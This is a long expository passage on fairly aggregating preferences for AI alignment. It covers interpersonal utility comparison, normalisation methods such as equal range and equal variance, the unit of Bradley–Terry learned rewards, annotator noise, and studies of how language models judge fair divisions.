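Moore and colleagues describe the rates as ballpark figures. They had to treat measures such as a value's support for an action as if they were utilities, and the rates depend on how they scaled these measures. In their Value Kaleidoscope example, the scores run from 1 to 2, so the highest is only twice the lowest, whereas in the survey it is 101 times the lowest. The narrower range makes disagreements rarer. Even a rate of 1% would mean many different decisions in a system that makes millions of them.

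### Do language models choose as people do?

In 2024, Moore and colleagues also gave their main set of scenarios to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When the rules disagreed, it picked the product rule's proposal in 255 of 288 responses and never picked the sum rule's. But when the rules agreed, it chose their shared proposal in only 78 of 160, so it wasn't simply applying the product rule.

Later tests gave mixed results. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to find the fairest way to divide goods among people who valued them differently. People given the same problems often chose the most equal outcome, but the models rarely proposed it. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose from a list of divisions instead, they consistently preferred equality. Moore and colleagues had also offered a list,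 which may help explain why GPT-4 seemed to disfavor the sum rule's choices.

An equal division can also have a lower product of utilities than an unequal one. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's examples, an equal division gives two people utilities of 35 each, for a product of 1,225, while an unequal division gives them 80 and 40, for a product of 3,200. Evidence that people or models like equal outcomes is therefore not necessarily evidence for the product rule.

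Other researchers find that models tend to favour total welfare over equality. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that most of 20 models favoured group productivity even when it led to severe inequality, but limits on answer length or social pressure in the prompt easily changed their allocations. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) found that several models put collective welfare ahead of equal benefits even when told to be fair. Models followed a desired criterion best when the prompt stated it as a formula, without the word "fairness".

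In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked newer models and 150 people the same questions about whether their own share of some treasure was acceptable. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model tested, gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4. Most models accepted fewer divisions than people did, except when nobody would prefer another person's share. When swapping shares would have benefited both sides, every model agreed to it in over 80% of cases, while people agreed in fewer than half. Most models never gave up value to help someone else, but a substantial fraction of people did. Han and colleagues also fine-tuned Phi-4 on the human answers, and it learned to repeat the most common answer instead of reflecting the range of human views.

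## Can the strength of preferences be compared between people?

The surveys about compromises gave every participant a common measure, such as dollars saved or points of life satisfaction, but the preferences that people reveal through their choices have no common measure. To add them up, someone has to decide how much a step on Ann's scale counts relative to a step on Bob's. There is fair evidence that we can roughly compare how people feel. But the usual methods for combining separate preference scales give people equal influence, whether or not their preferences are equally strong.

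### Two kinds of scepticism

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) wrote that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". Neither Ann nor Bob can look into the other's mind. Robbins wanted economists to keep to claims they can check. We can ask people how much pork they would buy at each price, or watch them shop, but neither method shows whether Ann enjoys her pork more than Bob enjoys his.

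Robbins's 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* gives the example of a Brahmin who tells a British official that he is ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but saw no way to refute him by the methods that settle factual disputes. Robbins thought the assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction had to come from ethics. He also thought his disagreement with economists who made such comparisons had very little practical importance.

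Arrow's claim that such comparisons have "no meaning" is stronger than the claim that nobody can observe them. A comparison that nobody can observe may still be true or false, just as it either rained on a certain field ten thousand years ago or it didn't. The subtitle of Coakley's *Interpersonal comparisons of the good* (2015), "epistemic not impossible", describes the problem as one of knowledge.

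Arrow is right if utility is only a number that represents someone's choices between lotteries, because the number's unit and zero are arbitrary. But this shows only that we can't compare the strength of two people's desires from their lottery choices alone. It doesn't follow that nobody ever wants anything more than someone else does, unless those choices are all there is to the strength of a desire, which is hard to believe. For example, someone who has just burned a hand wants cold water more than someone who is about to rinse an apple.

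Robbins's point is harder to dismiss, because no instrument measures satisfaction directly. But the same doubt applies to the claim that other people feel anything. We accept that they feel pain because that best explains their behavior, given that their bodies resemble ours. The same kind of inference supports rough comparisons of how strongly people feel, although it becomes weaker when they show their feelings differently.

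### Imagining someone else's life

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets, and he suggested finding the weights by imagination. An observer asks whether it would be better to be Ann, with her circumstances and tastes, or Bob, with his. The observer has to imagine having their tastes as well as their circumstances, because someone who gets seasick shouldn't judge a sailor's life by imagining being sick on the boat. Philosophers call a preference between such combinations of circumstances and tastes an extended preference.

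Suppose the observer's extended preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the observer follows Ann's preferences when comparing two ways of being Ann and Bob's when comparing two ways of being Bob. Then the observer's utility for being Ann is a × (Ann's utility) + b, and for being Bob it is c × (Bob's utility) + d. The constants a and c put the two utilities in a common unit, and b and d make their levels comparable.

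The observer's preferences between lotteries over lives reveal these constants. Let Ann's and Bob's scales each run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. One lottery gives the observer a 1/3 chance of being Ann at her best and a 2/3 chance of being Bob at his worst. Another gives a 1/3 chance of being Ann at her worst and a 2/3 chance of being Bob at his best. If the observer is indifferent between them, a/3 must equal 2c/3, so the distance from worst to best is twice as great for Ann as for Bob.

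It is unclear whose tastes the observer should use to choose between the two lives. Ann's and Bob's tastes determine what is best for each of them, but not whether it is better to be Ann or Bob. An ambitious observer may prefer to be a struggling composer, while an easygoing one may prefer to be a contented gardener. These observers will arrive at different constants, and each comparison will partly reflect the observer's own values.

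Harsanyi replied that biology, upbringing and other causes shape the observer's tastes too, and that we can make these causes part of the life being imagined. Since the same psychological laws apply to everyone, all observers should then agree. John Broome objected in 1993 that the cause of a preference is not its object. The ambitious observer may know exactly which upbringing produced the ambition and still prefer the composer's life. If the observers still disagree, someone has to combine their extended preferences, which raises the original problem again.

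Imagination is therefore more useful when observers' values make little difference, as when we compare a toothache with a mild itch, than when people disagree about what makes a life or a chatbot's answer good.

A comparison that anyone can calculate may still be the wrong one to use. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility represents strength of preference, the only way to compare it between people is to set everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1. But he did not think this comparison was morally important. It shows how far up their own ranking each person is, which may not be a good reason to help one person instead of another. If two travellers make identical lottery choices about their holidays, moving either of them from worst to best counts the same on Hausman's scale, even if far more is at stake for one of them. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal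 and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) reject the claim that this is the only method, because several others are available. But those methods also treat the two travellers alike, so Hausman's moral point applies to them too.

### Do people use rating scales alike?

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly how they feel. If two people both rate their happiness at 7 out of 10, we can treat them as equally happy when four conditions hold:

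- Happiness comes in degrees, and the differences between them have sizes.
- Equal steps in happiness lead to equal steps in the reported number.
- Each person uses the scale in the same way over time.
- Different people use it in the same way.

The last three conditions require each person's scale to be linear, to stay the same over time, and to match other people's scales. Random deviations from these conditions largely cancel out when we average over a large group, but they still matter when we compare two individuals. Systematic deviations, such as a national habit of avoiding high scores, also distort the averages.

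The theory of communication gives one reason to expect people to use rating scales in the same way. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation generally try to make themselves understood. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. People who want a researcher to understand their rating similarly have to guess how others will use the scale. The obvious solution is to space the numbers evenly and let the ends stand for the worst and best that people really experience. Nobody could expect a stranger to pick the same uneven spacing, since there are countless possibilities.

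Some evidence suggests that people space the numbers evenly. In a 2008 study by Andrew Oswald, people marked their own height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and their marks rose almost in a straight line with their measured height. When Bernard van Praag asked people to place labels running from "very bad" to "very good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000, they left roughly equal gaps. Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked people about their moods twice, a week apart, and the answers changed by about the same amount whether people were generally happy or unhappy. If each point on the scale stood for a tenfold increase in happiness, the moods of people who answered 9 would have to swing ten times as widely as those of people who answered 8 to produce the same change in their answers.

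Evidence that different people use the same scale is less direct. When YouGov asked people in Britain and the United States to score 31 words such as "terrible" and "excellent" from 0 to 10, the two countries' averages were often only fractions of a point apart ("good" scored 6.92 in Britain and 7.08 in the United States). John Helliwell and colleagues found that factors such as income and corruption predict life satisfaction by similar amounts around the world. They also found that immigrants to Canada from more than 100 countries report about as much life satisfaction as other Canadians, although average satisfaction differs widely between their countries of origin.

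The main contrary evidence comes from ratings of imaginary people. Viola Angelini and colleagues asked Europeans to rate the life of John, a 63-year-old widower with heart problems who often sees his children and grandchildren, and the ratings differed between countries. In one set of European data, 64% of Danes but only 16% of the French said they were very satisfied with their own lives. This gap disappeared when the researchers corrected for how each nation rated the imaginary people. The correction assumes that everyone imagines the same quality of life for John and differs only in how they use the words. But about 30% of Germans rated him satisfied or very satisfied and another 30% rated him dissatisfied or very dissatisfied, probably because they disagreed about his life and not about what "satisfied" means.

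That is a good reason to distrust the correction, but the evidence on the other side also depends on assumptions. Immigrants may have learned the Canadian way of answering. Unemployment could also lower ratings by the same number of points in two countries while hurting people half as much in one of them, if each point on their scale stood for half as much feeling. Other studies suggest that some people judge their happiness against their own past, or their health against others of their age.

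On balance, comparing the average ratings of large groups is reasonable, and comparing two individuals is riskier. Most of the evidence is about happiness and life satisfaction, but a person can strongly prefer an outcome that will not affect how they feel. None of the evidence shows that two annotators mean the same thing when they call a response "much better".

### Equal range and equal variance

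When developers have only each person's utilities, they can still normalise them to give the scales a common form. Suppose two people have the following utilities for four options, and we don't know how their units compare.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total, equal range | Total, equal variance | Product of gains over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.35 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 | 0.05 |
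| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equal-range method, used in relative utilitarianism and Hausman's scale, treats the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone. Both people's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so we can add them directly, and B has the highest total.

Equal variance uses all four utilities. For each person, we average the utilities, square each option's distance from that average, and average the squares to get the variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Person 1's average is 0.2625 and the standard deviation is about 0.426. Person 2's average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation gives everyone a standard deviation of 1, and A wins.

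The results differ because person 2 puts two options at the top and two at the bottom, which gives the largest standard deviation that four utilities between 0 and 1 can have. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore stretches person 1's scale by 17% relative to person 2's. Moving from B to A raises person 1's utility by 0.95 and lowers person 2's by 1, so A wins if person 1's scale is stretched by a little over 5%.

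A third approach measures everyone's gains from a shared zero point. If D is what happens without agreement, the product rule picks B, the only option that makes both people better off than D. The rule gives equal weight to equal proportional changes in each person's gain. Adding the gains instead would require a common unit. Dividing each person's gains by the largest gain available to them would provide one, but it would give the same result as equal range because D is the worst option for both people.

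### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend equal variance on the grounds that it gives everyone an equal say. They mostly discuss the closely related problem of how someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against one another, but they intend the argument to apply to people too.

Their case against equal range concerns Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and gives a 1% chance to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. On her form of utilitarianism, nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. Sophie can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. Equal range makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if she gave the absolutist theory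 only a 0.000001% chance. The absolutist theory has this much influence because it sorts nearly all options into two classes, much as person 2 does.

They also reject two methods that equalise the distance from the average option to either the best or the worst one. Suppose one person has many good options and a few terrible ones, and another person's utilities are the exact reverse. The two should have the same influence, but either method gives one of them more.

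The main argument starts with someone who is indifferent between all the options and so has no influence on the result. The further a person's utilities are from being all equal, the more influence the person has. With four options, we can treat a person's utilities as a point in four-dimensional space and measure its distance from the nearest point where all four are equal. Rescaling everyone's utilities to make this distance the same gives everyone equal influence, but the result depends on how we measure distance.

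| How to measure distance from indifference | What becomes equal | Stretch of person 1's scale relative to person 2's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest difference on any one option | Range | None | B |
| A straight line | Variance | 17% | A |
| The sum of the differences | Average distance from the median | 90% | A |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the straight line because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they accept that it isn't obviously correct.

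A second argument is based on an analogy between people and voters. If everyone should have the same chance of changing the result, we have to equalise the average difference between pairs of options, which also picks A. If we also count how much each person gains when they change the result, we get equal variance again. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively recommend it.

Both arguments start from the idea that everyone should have an equal say. They cannot show that people's preferences are equally strong. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three things that a normalisation might do. It might describe how utilities really compare, replace the real comparison with a fairer one (for example, by limiting the influence of someone with enormously strong preferences), or give people a way to reach an agreement when no real comparison exists.

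Equal range and equal variance do poorly at the first task. They use only each person's own utilities, so when two people make the same lottery choices, these methods treat them alike, even if one cares passionately and the other hardly cares. They suit the other two tasks better, where the case for them is like the case for giving each citizen one vote.

### The influence of options nobody chooses

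Arrow's objection to relative utilitarianism applies here too, because an option that nobody wants can change the winner. If we add option E, worth 0 to person 1 and −0.2 to person 2, rescaling raises A to 0.17 for person 2, and A wins under equal range by 1.17 to 1.05.

Under equal variance, even adding a copy of an option can change the winner. A was winning, but if we add a second version of A that both people value exactly as they do A, person 1's utilities become more spread out. Person 1's scale then shrinks relative to person 2's, and B wins by 2.14 to 2.07.

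We could avoid this by giving each option a weight and splitting A's weight between the two copies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by their probability under a fixed starting estimate, made before the person learns anything about the world. This prevents the scales from shifting as people learn more, but someone has to choose the starting estimate.

We must also decide whether to normalise separately for each decision or once for all of them. If only two options are available, everyone who isn't indifferent has the same gap between them after normalisation, so the decision becomes a majority vote. Suppose Ann ranks three options X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Cem ranks them Z, X, Y. Then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which forms a cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method of this kind can produce such cycles if we apply it separately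 to each decision. Normalising separately also gives someone whose home is at stake no more say than someone choosing a paint colour.

Normalising once across all the decisions a person might face avoids both problems. But it requires us to know where each option stands among all possible options, which is much harder. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they are asking which choice is correct. They leave open which procedure people should follow in practice.

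### Are comparisons necessary at all?

Sen's impossibility result seems to leave a choice between comparing people's utilities and dropping the independence condition, which prevents other options from affecting how a pair is ranked. Arrow and Sen stressed the need for comparisons, but most social choice theorists now say that dropping independence works just as well. Baccelli (2022) argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that the two responses are much more alike than they seem.

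Two rules support the modern view. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another option, then adds the points. It needs only ordinal scales, while relative utilitarianism, or equal range, needs cardinal scales. Both rules follow unanimous preferences without making anyone a dictator or assuming that people's utilities are comparable. They violate only one of Arrow's conditions, independence.

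Baccelli agrees that these rules refute the claim in its original form, but both still compare people. In the example with four options, B is 5% of the way from worst to best for person 1 and 100% of the way for person 2. This remains true whatever unit and zero we choose for each person, so we can compare the two positions without assuming that their utilities are comparable. The independence condition stops us from using these positions when we rank A against B, because the positions also depend on people's utilities for options such as D. Dropping the condition allows the comparison. In the Borda count, we compare the number of options that each person ranks below a given one, which Baccelli does not count as information about welfare.

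When each person's utilities are positive and measured on a separate ratio scale, the product rule satisfies independence without a common unit. But it still compares people by how many times better off each is under one option than under another. Baccelli therefore revises the old claim to say that a rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator must compare either people's welfare or some other facts about them.

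Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had dismissed a similar claim as not very profound, because even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli answers that the revised claim explains the role of the supposedly irrelevant options, which is to provide a standard for the comparisons. Arrow had noticed this by 1967, when he wrote that such options "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

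The disagreement is partly about what to call a comparison, but it also matters in practice. A developer who adopts equal range because they believe utilities can't be compared has still decided that the difference between worst and best counts the same for everyone. Baccelli does not say whether ranks or positions between 0 and 1 are a fair basis for collective decisions. Hausman raises that question, and a developer has to answer it before choosing a measure.

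### Incentives to exaggerate

People may change their answers if they know that a system will normalise them. Under equal range, they gain by moving options to the ends of the scale. In the example, if both people are honest, B wins and person 1 gets a utility of only 0.05. If person 1 instead reports a utility of 0 for B, then A, B and C tie at 1, and drawing lots between them gives person 1 an expected utility of 0.35.

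Suppose people know nothing about what others will report, and think each extra point for an option adds equally to its chance of winning. Under equal range, their best strategy is to give 1 to every option they consider better than average and 0 to the rest. The system would then receive little more than a list of the options each person approves of.

Equal variance discourages this, because extreme answers increase the variance and so shrink the person's scale. Under the same assumptions about what people know, honest reports are the best strategy, but they may not be if people can predict what others will say. In the example, A wins under equal variance, although its utility to person 2 is 0. If person 2 pretends to dislike C and reports utilities of 0, 1, 0 and 0, B wins by 2.43 to 2.35.

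No normalisation can remove the problem completely. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that if a normalisation has no dictator and leads to choices that respect unanimous preferences, then it is vulnerable to lying and irrelevant options can change the result.

Measuring gains from a zero point creates other opportunities for manipulation. In the earlier example, Bob gets $33.33 of the $100 because his utility is the square root of his dollars. If he claimed that his utility rose evenly with money, as Ann's does, he would get $50. Threats can also change the split. Suppose two people whose utilities equal their dollars are dividing $1, and one can destroy $20 of the other's money if they fail to agree. The victim gains at least $20 from any agreement, so the product of their gains is largest when the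 person making the threat takes the whole dollar.

Lying can make the result better for the group. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that comparing utilities is legitimate when we evaluate voting rules, and that strategic voting is beneficial if we judge the outcomes by total utility. For example, if the two people's original scales share a unit, Person 2's lie raises their true total utility from 1 to 1.05.

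## What unit does a learned reward have?

The unit of a learned reward measures how consistently a person chooses between responses, and people can choose consistently without caring much. Learned rewards also have no meaningful zero. They therefore supply neither the common unit that the sum rule needs nor the zero point that the product rule needs. (Utility in this section means strength of preference, and a reward is an estimate of it based on someone's choices.)

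### What comparisons reveal

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons can't determine where zero is. Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so we can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily a better response than a piece of code that scores 2. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), scores are comparable only if similar training comparisons connect the items being scored.

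The unit seems more secure. A gap of 1 always stands for odds of about 2.7 to 1, which means choosing the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. But this holds only because the model fixes the amount of noise in people's choices. Suppose an annotator's preference for response y over response z has strength d, and s measures how much the annotator's judgement varies from one occasion to the next. A more general formula is

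P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/s)).

Only the ratio d/s affects the choices. Someone with d = 2 and s = 1 picks y 88% of the time, and so does someone with d = 4 and s = 2. The second person's preference is twice as strong and their judgement twice as unsteady, but no one could distinguish the two people from their choices, even with unlimited comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as the special case in which s is 1 for everyone.

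A developer can impose another constraint instead of fixing s. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) personalises models by estimating how much weight a person gives to different rewards, and it requires each person's weights to add up to one. Both the weights and the noise can then have definite values. But this constraint is a normalisation, much like setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1, and it isn't evidence that people care equally.

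The unit doesn't matter when a developer trains on one person's rewards. If the developer doubles every score and doubles β, the weight of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, training produces the same policy. For linear rewards, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that the policies a developer can reach by varying β don't depend on the unit. The unit matters when a developer adds one person's scores to another's.

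### Strong preferences and steady choices

People choose inconsistently for many reasons, including haste and lack of expertise. If one of two answers to a medical question contains a subtle dosage error, hurried annotators may split evenly between them, although all would strongly prefer the correct answer if someone pointed out the error. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices would give the two answers equal scores.

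Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by setting the log-odds of a choice equal to

attention × (difference in reward) + default tendency.

The reward here is the one the annotator would assign after taking in all the relevant information. The default tendency covers habits such as favouring the longer answer. Xing proves that we can learn only the total from comparisons, so a near-even split may mean that two answers are equally good or that annotators missed the difference. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help us distinguish these cases. Even if we knew how attentive annotators were, halving their attention would require about four times as many labels to find out which answer is better.

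Uneven attention can put one person's preferences in the wrong order. In an example of Xing's, the true rewards of responses A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The difference between B and C is easy to see, but the other differences are not. With suitable numbers, the annotator picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The annotator picks the better response more often in every pair, but the fitted scores are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because the annotator picks it over C so often.

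Xing looked for signs of this problem in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on answers from different language models. In 15,001 votes covering 74 pairs of models, about 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single set of scores could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%. The excess is statistically significant but small, and mixing voters with different tastes could also cause it.

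### One decisive annotator and two hesitant ones

The choice of unit can determine which response a group gets. Suppose three annotators compare responses X and Y many times. One picks X 95% of the time, and the other two each pick Y 80% of the time.

| How we combine the choices | Support for X | Support for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add separate Bradley–Terry rewards | 2.94 | 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77 | X |
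| The same, but with the first annotator's rewards halved | 1.47 | 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77 | Y |
| Add separate rewards, assuming bell-shaped noise | 1.64 | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | Y |
| Fit one reward to the pooled choices | 45% | 55% | Y |

In the first row, each annotator has their own reward model, and the gap between X and Y is the log-odds of their choices. The first annotator's gap is larger than the other two gaps combined, so the sum rule selects X.

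The second row shows the result if this annotator was simply more careful than the others, and the same preference would have produced log-odds of only 1.47 at their pace. The sum rule then selects Y, although nobody's preferences have changed.

The third row replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with another standard one, which assumes normally distributed noise. The two curves have similar shapes, but the normal one converts extreme percentages into relatively smaller reward differences. Choices between X and Y alone can't show which curve is right, because either one can reproduce any percentage. Comparisons with other responses could help, but only if the annotator is equally attentive in every comparison.

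The result in the first row is also fragile. If the first annotator picked X 94% of the time instead of 95%, Y would win by 2.77 to 2.75. With a hundred comparisons, that percentage has a standard error of about two points, so we couldn't tell the two cases apart. An annotator who always picks X has an infinite reward gap and outweighs any number of people who sometimes pick Y. Someone who always chooses British spelling would have unlimited influence over spelling, even if they barely cared about it.

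In the pooled fit, an annotator who always picked X would raise X's share only from 45% to about 47%. Pooling limits the influence of decisive annotators, but it does so by applying its own voting rule.

Adding log-odds makes more sense when the question has a correct answer and the three people are independent witnesses. Suppose one is right 95% of the time and the other two 80%. If the first says X and the others say Y, the odds are 19 to 16 in favour of X, which is what adding the log-odds gives. A more reliable witness deserves more weight on a question of fact, but having steady tastes doesn't give someone a stronger claim to get what they want.

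### What the sum and product rules lack

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) defend adding people's rewards. They ask which ways of combining rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums do, which excludes both the product rule and the minimum rule. They recommend the plain average because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

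The reason is the same as in d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem. We may add a different constant to each person's scores, and the sum is the only one of the three rules whose choice this never changes. But Shirali and colleagues get a common unit by assuming that the same curve, with the same amount of noise, describes everyone's choices. If the amount of noise can differ between people, we can halve one annotator's scores and leave the others unchanged, and the table shows that this can change the sum rule's choice. Their result therefore supports adding only if equal log-odds should count equally, which is the point in dispute. They acknowledge that how to combine rewards is a social and policy question.

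The product rule doesn't need a common unit, but it needs a zero for each person, which has to come from outside the comparisons. We could set each annotator's zero at the average of their learned reward over the starting model's responses to a prompt. Gains would then be measured from that zero, much as Nash measured them from what each person gets if there is no agreement.

Some training methods already measure rewards relative to the starting model. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The implied reward of a response is β log(π/π₀), which is zero when training leaves the response's probability unchanged. This shows that such a reference point is available, although Shirali and colleagues use the quantity to analyse training and don't propose it as a zero for the product rule.

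The result would depend on how good the starting model is. Suppose each of the three annotators rates their less preferred response 1 unit above the starting model's average. The gains are then 3.94, 1 and 1 under X and 1, 2.39 and 2.39 under Y. Their products are 3.9 and 5.7, so Y wins. X would win if the starting model were much worse, so that the less preferred response was more than about 11 units above the model's average. If the starting model produced only X and Y, equally often, each response would give at least one annotator a negative gain, and the product rule would have no sensible answer.

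### Just-noticeable differences

According to one theory, the unreliability of people's choices is a good unit. The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." On this view, the smallest improvement Ann can notice counts the same as the smallest Bob can notice. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) derives a form of the sum rule from this idea.

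People can't detect very small differences. The psychologist Duncan Luce gave the example that nobody can taste the difference one grain of sugar makes to a cup of coffee. If indifference were transitive, a person who is indifferent between n and n + 1 grains for every n would be indifferent between any two amounts of sugar. Luce therefore proposed that someone prefers x to y only when the difference in utility, u(x) − u(y), is greater than a threshold δ, the just-noticeable difference. Psychologists often set this threshold at the smallest difference that a person detects at least 75% of the time.

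A person's choices determine the number of just-noticeable differences between two options, and this number hardly depends on how we number the utilities. We can therefore say, for example, that one option is two just-noticeable differences better for Ann and one worse for Bob.

To turn these counts into a rule, Argenziano and Gilboa add one condition, called Consistency. If a change affects only one person's goods, society prefers the change exactly when that person does, so if the person can't tell the difference, society is indifferent too. They also assume society has its own threshold.

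1. Hold Bob's goods fixed and improve Ann's. Society must begin to notice the improvement at exactly the point where Ann does, so one just-noticeable difference for Ann is worth exactly one for society.
2. The same is true of Bob, and it remains true however well off Ann is.
3. Now consider a change that gives Ann two just-noticeable differences and costs Bob one. We can make it in two stages. Society's utility first rises by two of its thresholds and then falls by one, so the change is an improvement.

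For changes in whole steps, society must therefore rank outcomes by

u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ.

Argenziano and Gilboa call this weighted utilitarianism, because each person's weight is one divided by their threshold. Ng, who had proved a similar result in 1975 and called it unweighted, comments that the two results are the same. If we measure everyone's utility in just-noticeable differences, all the weights are equal.

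The theory gives attractive answers in some cases. A disabled driver notices every extra 100 metres from the shop, while a healthy one may not, so the disabled driver should get the nearer parking space. The first $100 a person can spend each day probably makes more noticeable differences to their life than the second $100, which supports taxing the rich at higher rates.

But noticing a difference is not the same as caring about it. Suppose we must divide an excellent bottle of wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur and someone who knows little about wine. Under the theory, the connoisseur gets the better bottle because they notice more differences between the two. Argenziano and Gilboa agree that this seems unfair, especially if the connoisseur learned to appreciate wine by being rich enough to drink it. They reply that the other person's taste might improve with practice, and that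 society should count the differences they would notice then. This reply doesn't help someone who will never learn to tell the wines apart but would still like the better one.

Changes that nobody notices also cause a problem. If millions of people each gave one cent to the same person, none of them would notice the loss, but the recipient would be rich. Argenziano and Gilboa don't want to endorse such a scheme, and Consistency doesn't require them to, because it applies only when one person's goods change. They criticise Ng's 1975 proof for assuming that a change is good if at least half the people notice an improvement and nobody notices a loss. With two people, that assumption makes it good to take an unnoticeable cent from one to help the other. Ng replies that Argenziano and Gilboa's sum would also count that transfer as good, and that the 1975 assumption doesn't support the scheme with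 millions of donors, since only one person notices a gain.

Ng also points out that Consistency is convincing only if people care about nothing but their own goods, and if public goods stay the same. To cover other cases, Ng suggests holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their goods. The same result follows, but consumer choices alone no longer establish it.

The connection to preference learning is an inference, since neither Argenziano and Gilboa nor Ng discusses reward models. If a just-noticeable difference is one that an annotator detects 75% of the time, it corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of log 3, or about 1.1, for every annotator. Adding the annotators' separate rewards then counts just-noticeable differences. In the example with three annotators, X is better by about 2.7 just-noticeable differences for the first annotator, and Y is better by a total of about 2.5,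 split equally between the other two, so X wins.

A developer who accepts Edgeworth's principle therefore has a reason to add rewards. But the case is weaker for a shared chatbot than for parking spaces, because a new answer changes what everyone receives. This makes it more like a public good, and Consistency in its original form doesn't cover it. Another problem is that if annotators can't see the dosage error in the medical example, the theory counts the difference between the answers as less than one step, although the error could kill someone.

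### Why pooled comparisons can't reveal average utility

A developer who accepts the Bradley–Terry unit still can't use comparisons from many people to find the response with the highest average reward if nobody recorded who made each comparison.

Together, the three annotators pick X 45% of the time, and their average reward gap is (2.94 − 1.39 − 1.39)/3, or about 0.06 in favour of X. In a group where every person picks X 45% of the time, the average gap is about 0.20 in favour of Y. Both groups produce the same pooled data, however much of it the developer collects, but the sum rule picks X for the first group and Y for the second.

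The problem arises because the curve that links rewards to choices flattens towards the ends. Raising someone's reward gap from 0 to 1.39 raises the chance that they pick the better response by 30 percentage points, from 50% to 80%. A slightly larger increase, from 1.39 to 2.94, adds only another 15. Strong preferences therefore affect a pooled percentage too little. Halpern and colleagues note that the average could be recovered if the curve were a straight line, since each unit of reward would then add the same number of percentage points. But a straight line would eventually give probabilities above 100%, which is impossible.

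Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility from Bradley–Terry to continuous choice curves in general. They also show that the amount of noise can change the result of pooled training even when rewards stay the same. Two equally large groups have these rewards for three responses:

| Response | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

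Response 2 has the highest average. If annotators compare all pairs equally often and the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices, training on the pooled comparisons ranks response 1 above response 2. If everyone's choices become half as sensitive to differences in reward, this order reverses.

The error can be modest. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of annotator, who preferred short, medium-length and long text. A reward model trained on their pooled comparisons agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. But the simulated annotators share a unit by design, so this test can't show how well the method would work with real people. Recording which comparisons come from the same person can make it possible to recover the average reward under suitable assumptions, but it doesn't show that people's units are equal.

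### Ratings instead of comparisons

Developers could ask annotators to rate responses on a fixed scale instead, but people use rating scales differently. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) warned that one person's points aren't necessarily worth as much as another's, even on the same scale. In translation, showing annotators examples of a correct and an incorrect answer might give them all the same endpoints. Open-ended conversation has no such examples, because many different answers can be good.

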